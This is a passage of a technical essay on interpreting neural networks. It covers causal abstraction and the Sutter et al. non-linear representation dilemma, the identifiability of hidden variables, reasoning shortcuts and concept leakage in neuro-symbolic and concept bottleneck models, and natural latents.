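The alignment map sets *B*₁ to 1 if *h*₁ = *h*₂ and *B*₂ to 1 if *h*₃ = *h*₄. It does not use the second hidden layer. Setting *h*₃ and *h*₄ to 0, as if the second pair matched, makes the network output 0, or "yes". The corresponding intervention on the algorithm sets *B*₂ to 1. Since *B*₁ is already 1, the algorithm also outputs "yes".

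We can check all the remaining cases. For any input, (*h*₁, *h*₂) is (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and (*h*₃, *h*₄) also takes one of these three values, which makes nine combinations in total.

| *h*₁, *h*₂ | *h*₃, *h*₄ | Output | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | yes | yes |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.01 | no | no |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.01 | no | no |
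| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | yes | yes |

Researchers usually intervene by activation patching, also called an *interchange intervention*, which replaces activations with those from another input. Here such swaps can produce only the nine combinations in the table. No input sets *h*₁ and *h*₂ both to 1. If we force them both to 1 while the second pair matches, the map translates the activations to "same" and the algorithm outputs "yes", but the network outputs 0.02, or "no". The match between the network and the algorithm therefore holds only for activations that real inputs can produce.

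In larger networks, researchers measure *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For this network it is 100%.

### Rotating the activations

That network's weights were chosen by hand so that the algorithm would fit. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers who trained a network on the same task could not find separate groups of units for *B*₁ and *B*₂. The researchers did find a match after rotating the activations, that is, describing the same points in activation space along different axes.

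A small example from *Causal Abstraction* shows why this can be necessary. A network has to output 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. It stores them in two units, but turned through 20 degrees:

*y*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ + 0.34*x*₂ and *y*₂ = −0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂.

It outputs 1 if 1.28*y*₁ + 0.60*y*₂ equals 2, allowing for rounding, and otherwise 0.

Suppose we guess that *y*₁ stands for *x*₁. We run the network on (0, 1), which gives activations of (0.34, 0.94), and replace *y*₁ with its value for the input (1, 1), which is 1.28. If the guess were right, the network would now behave as if both inputs were 1. But the total is 1.28 × 1.28 + 0.60 × 0.94 = 2.20, so the output is 0.

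We can instead rotate both sets of activations back by 20 degrees first, which gives (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), and rotating that forward again gives (1.28, 0.60). The total is 2.00 and the output is 1, which matches the algorithm. The network did have a vehicle for *x*₁, but it was a direction in activation space rather than a unit.

With a trained network, nobody knows the angle in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, a method for learning it. A program performs many swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's, and adjusts the rotation to reduce disagreements, while the network's weights stay fixed. Based on the resulting match, the paper concludes that a network trained on the equality task "truly implements" the algorithm.

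No reversible translation adds or removes information, however complicated it is, so this property alone doesn't show that a rotation is harmless. The definition of causal abstraction also doesn't require the translation to be simple.

### A circuit that never compares the second pair

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the translation between network and algorithm does too much of the computation. A circuit for the equality task has two internal variables. *D*₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. *D*₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in one step and then copies to the output. No part of the circuit records whether the second pair matches.

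Even so, we can translate this circuit into the three-step algorithm. Let *B*₁ be *D*₁, and let *B*₂ be 1 if *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), *D*₁ is 1 and *D*₂ is 0, so *B*₂ is 0, which is correct because the second pair differs. This works for every input, because the final answer and the result for the first pair together determine the result for the second. The translation is reversible, and it also gives the right results for interventions if we choose them suitably. For instance, to set *B*₁ to 0, we must set *D*₁ to 0 and rewire *D*₂ so that it is 1 when the second pair differs.

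Many people would deny that this circuit carries out the algorithm. If it does, it represents "the second pair matches" through a relation between an earlier result and the final answer.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such matches are always available if nothing restricts the alignment map. They make five assumptions:

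1. One can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible output results from some setting of the activations.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. It has a unit for each variable, in layers that come in the right order, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
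5. The network solves the task.

It follows that *every* algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as far as interchange interventions are concerned.

The proof works by building a lookup table. Because no two inputs produce the same activations, one can give the activations new coordinates, each of which has a different value for every input. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input. To find the value of *B*₂, one looks up which input a coordinate's value belongs to and works out what the algorithm would compute for that input.

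A swap combines serial numbers from different inputs, which never happens in an ordinary run, so Sutter and colleagues can choose which activations the new combination translates back into. They choose unused activations that make the remaining layers produce the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption ensures that such activations exist. The network passes every test only because whoever built the map ran the algorithm beforehand and stored the results in the map.

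The hand-built equality network violates the second assumption, because the inputs (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1) produce the same activations in its hidden layers. When a network discards information like this, we can still rule out some algorithms. For example, one algorithm first copies *x*₁ into a variable and later compares that copy with *x*₂. If we run it on (0, 1, 0, 0) and swap in the copy from (1, 1, 0, 1), it answers "yes", but if we swap in the copy from (0, 0, 0, 1), it answers "no". The network can't reproduce this difference, since the activations to swap in are the same for both inputs, so no alignment map, however complicated, could match this algorithm to its hidden layers.

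However, networks in practical use may discard very little. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption when they have random weights, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, and no two produced the same activations.

### Matching networks that can't do the task

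The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one, using three types of map. The simplest assigns individual units to variables, the next is linear and amounts to a rotation, and the most flexible is a neural network that can be run backwards.

The first experiment used a network with three 16-unit layers, trained on the equality task. Linear maps matched the network to the three-step algorithm well in the early layers but much worse in the third. A researcher might have concluded that the network compares the pairs early on and has merged the results by the third layer. With the flexible map, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the difference that supported this conclusion disappeared. The flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, where guessing would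 score about 50%.

The other task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. A short story introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and ends just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses between the names using its one internal variable, which records the order in which they appear.

Only the two larger models learned to do this. But with the flexible map, the algorithm matched models of every size with 100% accuracy before any training, when their weights were random. After training, it also matched the two smaller models, which had never learned the task, though less accurately.

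These results go beyond the theorem, whose fifth assumption is that the network solves the task. A likely explanation is that a random network still preserves the order of the names somewhere in its activations. The map can then learn the task even though the language model hasn't, by detecting that order and selecting activations that happen to lead to the right name.

Training didn't always find a map. For the algorithm that copies the first input of the equality task, accuracy stayed near 50% with all three types of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on only 1,000 examples, it matched more than 99% of them, so it could memorise a small set but probably lacked the capacity for the huge lookup table in the proof.

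### Stones and programs

Philosophers raised a similar problem about computation. On one early view, a physical system runs a program if we can map its states onto the program's states so that they occur in the right order. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this makes computation trivial. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A and C while a stone in the sun warms from 10 to 13 degrees. If we map 10 degrees to A, 11 to B, 12 to A and 13 to C, the stone has run the program by this definition.

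The usual reply is that the stone matches only what the program did on one occasion. Given another input, the program would have passed through different states, but the stone would have warmed up exactly as it did. David Chalmers therefore held that a system implements a computation only if it has separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way.

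Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem is a stronger triviality argument, though many philosophers had presumed that such a requirement would end these arguments. Unlike the stone, the theorem's networks respond correctly to interventions on each variable, yet a match still exists for every algorithm. Preserving structure proves little when we can choose the mapping freely, as with the rearranged objects that left every sentence of a knowledge base true.

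### Should only linear maps count?

The most common remedy is to accept only linear maps. Each layer of a typical network starts by taking weighted sums of the activations before it, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction in them. The network may not be able to use information that only a ten-layer map can extract.

Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this restriction. They tested the largest Pythia model in their study at different stages of training. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only at the end. The most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout, so its accuracy showed nothing about what the model had learned.

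But a linear match can also mislead. Researchers have sometimes obtained above-chance results on random networks with such methods, and in Sutter and colleagues' experiments the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model. According to Sutter and colleagues' review, Makelov and colleagues found that changing activations along a direction can alter a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway that it doesn't normally use for that purpose. Others have replied that this depends on how one evaluates the change and defines a cause.

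Allowing only linear maps could also hide real variables. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's magnitude. The same symbol in two positions therefore lay along a single line, and no linear map can separate the positions. Other supposed counterexamples are weaker. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, but a linear map can pick out the plane that contains the circle. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a variable of an algorithm in a way that linear maps miss.

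That record is less reassuring than it seems because most of the searches used linear methods. If a linear map fails, the researcher can't tell whether the network lacks the variable or stores it in another way. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers can assume that networks encode variables linearly and perhaps miss some, or drop that assumption and find any variable in any network.

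### Complexity and new cases

Another remedy is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers who had the same debate about powerful probes proposed measuring how accuracy grows with a probe's complexity, or how short a description of the probe and its errors could be. These proposals didn't settle how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled answer for alignment maps either.

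A comparison with a random network can help even without such an answer. With an eight-layer map, the largest Pythia model matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, so the match is not evidence that the model learned the algorithm. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training. This shows that training made the relevant information easier to extract, though the model could use that information differently from the algorithm.

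The third remedy is to test the map on cases that played no part in constructing it. A lookup table has no entry for a new input, just as Norvig's table of handshakes had none for a tenth justice. Testing on ordinary held-out examples isn't strict enough, because the figure of over 80% for random networks came from examples the map had not seen in training. In a harder test, Sutter and colleagues trained the map for the Juana task on one set of names and tested it on another, and its accuracy was low. The map had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read their order.

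Such a failure counts against the map but not necessarily against the algorithm, since a better map might work for all names. Success is more informative. In a study described by Geiger and colleagues, Huang and colleagues examined models that judge whether a price lies between two others, and varied details such as the currency, from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. They located the algorithm's variables inside the models using only linear maps. Checking whether those variables were in place for a new input helped them predict whether a model would answer it correctly, including in cases where other methods did badly.

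Given results like this, Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable map exists, even a contorted one, though they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. The map gives us control over the network, because it specifies what to change inside to get each result the algorithm predicts. But we usually want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. To predict that, we need a map that fits how the system itself handles new inputs.

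Their example is a child who solves the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she uses the three-step algorithm and can tell an arrow that points up from one that points down, she should also be able to solve the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. If she can't, her internal state for the pair of faces represented at most "the same expression", not sameness in general.

This position is consistent, but it concedes most of what Sutter and colleagues claim. Under the generous definition, "the network implements this algorithm" is true of so many algorithms that an engineer learns nothing new from it. The useful finding is that an algorithm, linked to the network by a certain kind of map, predicted the network's behaviour in new cases. To report this properly, she has to specify the kind of map and the cases.

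### More than one algorithm

Even with a restricted map, several explanations may fit. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Méloux and colleagues found that many algorithms can match one network and that one algorithm can match different parts of the same network.

Some of these alternatives are compatible with the three-step algorithm. An algorithm that records only whether the first pair matches, and computes the rest in one step, is a less detailed version of it, so a network can match both. The circuit that copies its answer is a more serious problem, because it and the three-step algorithm translate into each other exactly, yet only one of them compares the second pair.

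We also have to choose how to describe a network's errors. Suppose a trained network follows the three-step algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different shapes as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents those shapes. But we could also write an algorithm that includes this exception. It would fit the network perfectly, and according to it the network misrepresents nothing. Geiger and colleagues conclude that to find mistakes in a network's internal states, we must sometimes prefer an algorithm that fits less well for other reasons, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the exceptional answer as an error and corrects it.

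*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that a valid interpretation has to be a causal abstraction, but cites Méloux and colleagues as a reason to think this isn't enough. It also objects that causal abstraction is all-or-nothing, which makes partial explanations hard to assess, and suggests using distances between a network's real-valued computations. Interchange-intervention accuracy already allows for partial matches, so a graded score alone wouldn't make causal abstraction sufficient. Distances might still help, because the lookup table in the theorem can give two almost identical sets of activations completely different serial numbers. Requiring nearby activations to stay close together after translation would exclude many such tables.

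### What the inputs stand for

If researchers agreed on which maps to accept and found that exactly one algorithm fitted a network, they would know what role each internal variable plays between the inputs and the outputs. Geiger and colleagues go further and say that *B*₂ can represent that two faces have the same expression. By Harding's criteria it does, because *B*₂ carries that information, the network uses the information, and *B*₂ could be wrong. But Geiger and colleagues reach this interpretation by assuming that the inputs already represent the faces and the output represents the answer. They explicitly set aside how the inputs and outputs come to do so.

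The assumption matters even in the hand-built network. Suppose a camera supplies *x*₃ and *x*₄, using 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. Then *B*₂ is 1 when the faces have the same expression. Now suppose another camera reverses the codes for the right-hand face and the right-hand shape, so that *x*₄ is 1 for a frown. Two smiling faces arrive as (1, 0), and *B*₂ is 0. With this camera, *B*₂ is 1 when the expressions differ, and *B*₁ is 1 when the shapes differ.

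The network still answers every question correctly, because swapping "same" and "different" for both pairs doesn't change whether the pairs agree. Its weights, the algorithm, the alignment map and the result of every intervention in the table are the same with both cameras. To find out whether *B*₂ = 1 means "same" or "different", one has to check how the camera codes a smile.

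## When must learned variables match the variables in the world?

With the second camera, the network still answered every question correctly, even though *B*₂ now meant the opposite. Anyone who can examine the camera can discover this. But when a network learns its own variables from data, perhaps nobody knows what produced the data, and we have to ask whether the same data could have led to different variables. Hidden variables are *identifiable* if the data and some stated assumptions determine them uniquely, up to harmless changes such as in their order or units.

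### Two sounds and two microphones

Suppose two microphones stand in a garden where the only sounds are rain, with loudness *r*, and a sprinkler, with loudness *s*. Each observation is a pair of numbers that mixes the two causes:

*x*₁ = 2*r* + *s* and *x*₂ = *r* + 2*s*.

If *r* and *s* vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the observations fill a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). Its sides point in the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are the contributions of the rain and the sprinkler. Someone who has only the recordings can therefore find both directions and unmix any observation. For example, (2.5, 2) must come from loudnesses of 1 and 0.5. She can't tell which is the rain or what units to use, but she has recovered the right variables up to order and scale.

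This method is called linear independent component analysis. It works if at most one of the causes follows a bell curve. If both do, the observations form an ellipse, which has no corners to show the directions.

A camera doesn't simply add up the things in front of it, so we would like to allow any reversible mixing function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the causes are then no longer identifiable. One way to see this is to construct a rival solution:

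1. Stretch the scale of each cause until its values follow the same bell curve, centred on 0. This changes *r* and *s* separately, so it doesn't mix them.
2. Plot each pair (*r*, *s*) as a point. The points form a round cloud that looks the same from every direction.
3. Rotate each point around the centre by 90 degrees for every unit of its distance from the centre. The cloud as a whole looks exactly as it did before, so the new coordinates *r*′ and *s*′ are also independent and follow the same bell curve.
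4. Define a new mixing function that first undoes this twist and then mixes the sounds as before. It turns *r*′ and *s*′ into exactly the same recordings.

The twist moves the point (1, 0) to (0, 1), (2, 0) to (−2, 0), and (3, 0) to (0, −3). Only the rain changes across the three original points, but both new variables change across the twisted ones. More recordings wouldn't help distinguish the two solutions, because both give every possible recording the same probability. There are also infinitely many other twists.

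Learning hidden variables from data alone therefore always requires some assumption about them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this to sparse autoencoders. A researcher who uses one has already assumed that the network's features lie along directions and that few of them are active at once, even if she thinks she is relying only on the network's activations.

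### Extra information that rules out the twist

Suppose we also know the season of each recording, and the rain's loudness varies more in winter while the sprinkler's varies more in summer. The cloud of points is then longer in the rain direction in winter and in the sprinkler direction in summer. The twist would now change the cloud, and *r*′ and *s*′ would not be independent within a season. Researchers call extra information like the season an auxiliary variable. In 2020 Khemakhem and colleagues proved a theorem that uses one. For two hidden variables whose averages and spreads both depend on the auxiliary variable, the theorem requires at least five values of the auxiliary variable with sufficiently different effects. The four seasons would be too few, but the twelve months might be enough.

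Recordings from several environments can help in the same way. If we put the same pair of microphones in many gardens with different weather, the garden replaces the season as the auxiliary variable. This works only if the microphones mix the sounds identically in every garden.

We can also assume *sparsity*, for instance that each cause affects only a few of the things we observe. Suppose some of fifty microphones pick up only the rain and others only the sprinkler. If we describe the recordings with *r*′ and *s*′, nearly all of them depend on both variables, so we would choose *r* and *s* if we prefer fewer connections between variables and recordings. But if every microphone picks up both sounds, this preference may lead us to the wrong variables.

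Interventions provide more direct information. If someone switches the sprinkler off and records while the rain varies, *s* stays constant, but *r*′ and *s*′ both change, as the twisted points above show. We can therefore reject this twist by requiring one learned variable to stay constant in those recordings.

### A theorem about interventions

Causal representation learning tries to recover hidden variables that may influence one another, as clouds influence rain. Ahuja, Mahajan, Wang and Bengio (2023), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, prove a theorem that uses interventions. In simplified form, it assumes that:

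- the observations are a polynomial function of the hidden variables, without noise, and one can work back from an observation to every term of the polynomial;
- the hidden variables vary enough to fill a region, rather than, say, always lying on a line;
- in a separate set of observations, someone has held one hidden variable at a fixed value while the others still fill a region;
- the learning program reconstructs every observation perfectly from its own variables, using a polynomial of the same degree, and one of its variables stays constant throughout the separate set.

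The theorem guarantees that this learned variable equals the one held fixed, apart from its scale and starting point. If there is such a set of observations for each hidden variable, the program can recover all the hidden variables, apart from their order, scale and starting points.

The proof first uses the assumption about polynomials to show that each learned variable is a weighted sum of the hidden ones plus a constant. Now suppose one learned variable is 0.7*r* + 0.5*s* + 2. If we hold *s* fixed, this sum still changes with the rain, which contradicts the requirement that it stay constant. The weight on *r* must therefore be zero, so the learned variable depends only on the sprinkler.

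Although the theorem doesn't name the variable, the person who switched off the sprinkler can label it "sprinkler" because she knows what she held fixed in the garden. This is the same kind of evidence as keeping the tank full by hand to test whether p3 meant an empty tank. But the guarantee depends on the theorem's assumptions, and nobody can check from the recordings alone that the recordings are a polynomial function of their causes.

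### Hidden variables that cause nothing

Many models generate data from hidden variables. They first draw values *z* from some distribution and then draw an observation *x* that depends on *z*. The probability of an observation is

p(*x*) = ∫ p(*x* | *z*) p(*z*) d*z*,

which adds up all the ways the model could have produced it. It is tempting to call *z* the causes of *x*, but the formula doesn't say that they are. Training only requires p(*x*) to fit the data, and the twisted variables *r*′ and *s*′ fit as well as the rain and the sprinkler.

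Suppose a model of street photographs first chooses how many umbrellas to show and then decides how many puddles to add. It could produce each kind of photograph in the right proportion, since umbrellas and puddles usually occur together. Increasing the number of umbrellas would also add puddles to the model's pictures, but umbrellas don't cause puddles in the world, and removing them would not dry the street. In other models, the hidden variables *z* can reasonably be treated as causes, for instance when they give the position and speed of an object that a camera is filming. In image generators that start from random noise, the noise causes the picture on the screen but corresponds to nothing in the scene shown. Whether hidden variables are causes in the world therefore has to be determined separately for each model.

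### Correct rules with the wrong concepts

One way to try to rule out unintended variables is to give the system correct rules. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network that extracts concepts from an input, such as an image, with explicit rules that derive an answer from those concepts. The training data usually label only the correct answers, because labelling every concept is expensive.

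Suppose a system receives two handwritten bits and has to output their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Engineers write this rule into the system, and a neural network has to learn to read the digits. The network could learn to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| Bits on the paper | Bits the network reads | Correct answer | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
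| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system can apply a correct rule and get every answer right while misreading every digit. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a *reasoning shortcut*. They define it as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true assignment. A badly trained network that also gets answers wrong does not count, because more training or more data could correct it.

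Marconato and colleagues also give a formula for counting shortcuts. Let *g* be the true concepts, α(*g*) the concepts the network reads, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. The number of mappings α that fit the data perfectly is the number for which

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*)

for every *g* that occurs in the data. One of these is the intended mapping, and the others are shortcuts. (The formula assumes that the network reads all inputs with the same true concepts alike, and that these concepts settle the answer.)

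Two bits can form four possible pairs. A network that reads both images together could map each pair to any of the four, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 mappings. The XOR rule allows each pair to be mapped to two of the four pairs, so 16 of these mappings give correct answers, and 15 of those are shortcuts.

| Additional requirement | Mappings that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| The network must be able to redraw the digits from what it read | 4 |
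| The system must also say whether both bits are 1 | 4 |
| The same network reads each digit separately | 2 |
| The same network reads each digit separately and must be able to redraw it | 2 |
| The same network reads each digit separately, and the system must also say whether both bits are 1 | 1 |
| The same network reads each digit separately, and someone labels the 0s | 1 |

These requirements correspond to the main remedies that Marconato and colleagues study. Reconstruction prevents the network from reading different digits as the same one, but still allows it to swap 0 and 1, since someone who knows about the swap can redraw both digits perfectly. Labels rule out the swap, and so does a second task, because a system that reads 0, 0 as 1, 1 would wrongly output that both bits are 1.

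### How often shortcuts occur

Counting shows which shortcuts are possible, but not which ones networks learn. Marconato and colleagues tested three common ways of combining a network with logic: DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. One task was to compute the XOR of three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The systems received the bits themselves rather than images, and saw every possible combination in training. The researchers trained each type of system until 30 runs fitted the answers almost perfectly, and all of these runs had learned a shortcut. When the systems had to add two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% of the successful runs had learned one.

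When Marconato and colleagues made the systems read each concept separately, the shortcuts disappeared from both tasks. This makes sense for three bits if the same reader handles all of them, because swapping 0 and 1 in all three would change the answer. With two bits, the two errors cancel out, so reading them separately would still leave one shortcut.

Reading the digits separately was also not enough for the systems to identify them correctly when the training data were incomplete. In another addition task, the systems saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and the two digits in a pair were either both even or both odd. A sum of 12 can come from 4 and 8 or from 5 and 7, so the systems could swap even digits for odd ones and still get the sum right. Marconato and colleagues used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The three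 types of system scored 85 to 99 for the sums but below 1 for the digits.

No single remedy worked reliably here. Adding some concept labels and a penalty that encouraged the systems to use all the digits raised digit scores to 88 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 41.5 for the Semantic Loss. In a different experiment, learning a second task was very effective. Systems that learned only to add scored about 0 for the digits and those that learned only to multiply scored between 38 and 78, but systems that learned both scored at least 98. The sum and product together identify the digits, so if two digits add up to 4 and their product is 3, they can only be 1 and 3.

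The problem also occurs with real photographs. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog to choose a car's actions from driving scenes, using 21 concepts such as whether the road is clear. It scored 71 on actions but only 39 on concepts. Training it with concept labels raised the concept score to 61 and lowered the action score slightly, to 68. An engineer who compared only the action scores would have chosen the system with the worse concepts.

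### When the rules change

A shortcut doesn't matter if people only want correct answers to the questions the system was trained on. It can matter if they also want correct explanations or want to reuse the network for another task. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule treats the two in the same way, so the network can confuse them and the car will still stop whenever it should. But if it then stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will be that the light was red. If engineers put the same network into an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might fail to stop for pedestrians.

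Such a car could pass a formal safety check. Engineers can prove that a system always stops when its variable `pedestrian` is true, but the proof doesn't protect pedestrians if that variable is true for red lights instead. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, define precisely what it means for a network to encode a knowledge base. Their definition relates the network's states to the meanings of logical sentences, but someone has to choose the mapping. A network can therefore encode a rule about pedestrians correctly under the chosen mapping even if the state mapped to `pedestrian` responds to something else in the camera's images.

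The later overview by Marconato and colleagues also connects shortcuts with identifiability. If different concepts can lead to the same answer, incorrect interpretations of the concepts also fit the data, even when the data is unlimited. This assumes that the network can learn any mapping. The remedies restrict which mappings it can learn or make the answers depend on more of the concepts.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Suppose a system must assign the numbers 0 to 3 to four unknown symbols A, B, C and D, given only that A + B = 1 and C + D = 5. It can swap the values of A and B, or of C and D, without violating either equation. Adding A + C = 2 connects the two equations and leaves only A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3.

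But connecting the rules isn't always enough. On a clock with four hours, numbered 0 to 3, adding 2 to both numbers in a sum moves the result by four hours, back to where it started. So no set of two-number sums on this clock can reveal that a system reads every number as 2 too high. XOR has the same problem because it is addition on a clock with two hours, where swapping 0 and 1 in both inputs moves the result by two hours. An engineer can look for such symmetries before training, when it is still easy to add a rule or a task that breaks them.

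### Concept bottlenecks

A more direct remedy is to tell the network which concepts to use. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first scores each named concept in a list, such as 0.9 for "red wing", and then calculates its answer from these scores alone. According to *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), each concept has its own neuron, and training requires labels for the concepts as well as for the answers. To avoid collecting these labels, some researchers take a list of concepts from a knowledge base, a dictionary of common words or a language model, then use a model trained on images and text to measure how well each word matches an image. This provides names with little work, but researchers still have to test whether the score for "red wing" depends on red wings.

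Even with correct labels, a concept's score can carry information that doesn't belong to the concept. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) describes this problem, called *concept leakage*. Suppose a bottleneck model must decide from a photograph whether to close a path, and it should close the path if there is ice. Its only concept is "wet", and wet paths are no more likely to be icy than dry ones.

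| Path | Score for "wet" | Rounded score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet, with ice | 0.98 | 1 | close |
| wet, without ice | 0.91 | 1 | leave open |
| dry, with ice | 0.12 | 0 | close |
| dry, without ice | 0.03 | 0 | leave open |

The rounded scores are all correct, so a test of the concept would find no errors. But the last step of the model can learn that 0.98 and 0.12 mean ice. A user who reads that the model closed the path because it was wet gets a false explanation. If she corrects the score of a wet path without ice from 0.91 to 1, the model may close the path even though her correction was accurate.

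One way to detect leakage is to compare the model's accuracy when it uses the raw scores with its accuracy when it uses the true concepts. If half of all paths are icy, the true value of "wet" allows only 50% accuracy here, while the raw scores allow 100%. One can also measure how much information the scores *S* carry about the answer *Y* once the true concepts *C* are known:

I(*Y*; *S* | *C*) = H(*Y* | *C*) − H(*Y* | *S*, *C*).

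In this example the leakage is one bit, which is all the information in the decision. If the model had to round its scores, the leakage would be zero. With many concepts, though, a network could still encode extra information in the pattern of its rounded scores by getting some concepts wrong. These errors would lower the accuracy of the concepts, which makes this form of leakage easier to notice.

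### Alignment between machine variables and human concepts

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, ask what relation between a machine's variables and a person's concepts would let the person name the variables correctly. They say the two are aligned if each machine variable in question depends on only one human concept and changes with it in a simple, steady way. For instance, a variable for temperature could use Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, but it shouldn't go up and down repeatedly as the day gets warmer. If the two are aligned, a person could change one concept at a time, see which machine variable responds, and give that variable the concept's name.

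The score for "wet" in the icy path example fails this test, because it also changes with ice. The car's variable for red lights fails if it also responds to pedestrians. The swapped bits seem to pass, since each variable depends on just one digit and changes whenever that digit does. This is reasonable, because someone who compared the variable with a few images would notice that 1 and 0 were the wrong way round, and could correct the label without retraining the network. Relabelling would fix the car's variable only if the new label were something awkward, such as "red light or pedestrian".

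The test is more complicated when human concepts depend on one another. Making a day rainy also makes it cloudier, so a machine variable for clouds will respond when rain changes. To find out whether the variable mixes the two, we have to change the rain while holding the clouds fixed. Alignment also depends on the person, since an expert may have a concept for something that a beginner can't tell apart from its surroundings.

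### Do models converge on the same variables?

The negative results concern what could happen, so large networks may still learn the right variables in practice. One reason to think so is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models grow more alike because they all approximate the same reality. Huh and colleagues argue that few representations suit many tasks, that bigger models are more likely to find them, and that training favours simple solutions. The first argument fits the experiments on shortcuts, in which a system that had to both add and multiply learned the digits much better than one that had to do only one of these.

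But the evidence for convergence, that different models represent the same inputs as similar, cannot identify individual variables. Suppose one model represents a garden by its rain and sprinkler values (*r*, *s*), and another uses the same points rotated by 45 degrees. A garden at (1, 0) moves to (0.71, 0.71), and one at (0, 1) moves to (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between them is 1.41 in both models. Rotation preserves all distances, so the same gardens are similar in both models, even though each coordinate in the second mixes rain and sprinkler. One direction in the second model still corresponds to rain, but the distances don't identify it.

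Landau and Keren distinguish two readings of the hypothesis. The weaker reading is that models converge on a shared statistical description of whatever generates their data. The stronger is that models increasingly recover the structure of reality, much as some philosophers think successful scientific theories do. Landau and Keren object to the stronger reading because agreement between models doesn't by itself show what a model represents. Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance correlations weakens the evidence for both readings.

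### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell give a mathematical reason to expect some convergence, in *Natural latents* (2024), and related work. Suppose Alice and Bob study a bent coin that somebody tosses ten thousand times on Monday and ten thousand times on Tuesday. The coin's chance of landing heads has two special properties:

- **Mediation:** if you know this chance, Monday's tosses tell you nothing more about Tuesday's.
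- **Redundancy:** you can work out the chance almost exactly from either day alone.

A hidden variable with both properties is a *natural latent*. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the tosses, and each uses a natural latent, *A* for Alice and *B* for Bob. Given *B*, the two days are independent. But *A* can be calculated from Monday alone and also from Tuesday alone. So, given *B*, *A* would have to be independent of itself, which is possible only if *B* already determines its value. By the same reasoning *A* determines *B*, so Alice and Bob can translate between their variables. (In the coin example this holds approximately, because even ten thousand tosses don't give the exact chance.)

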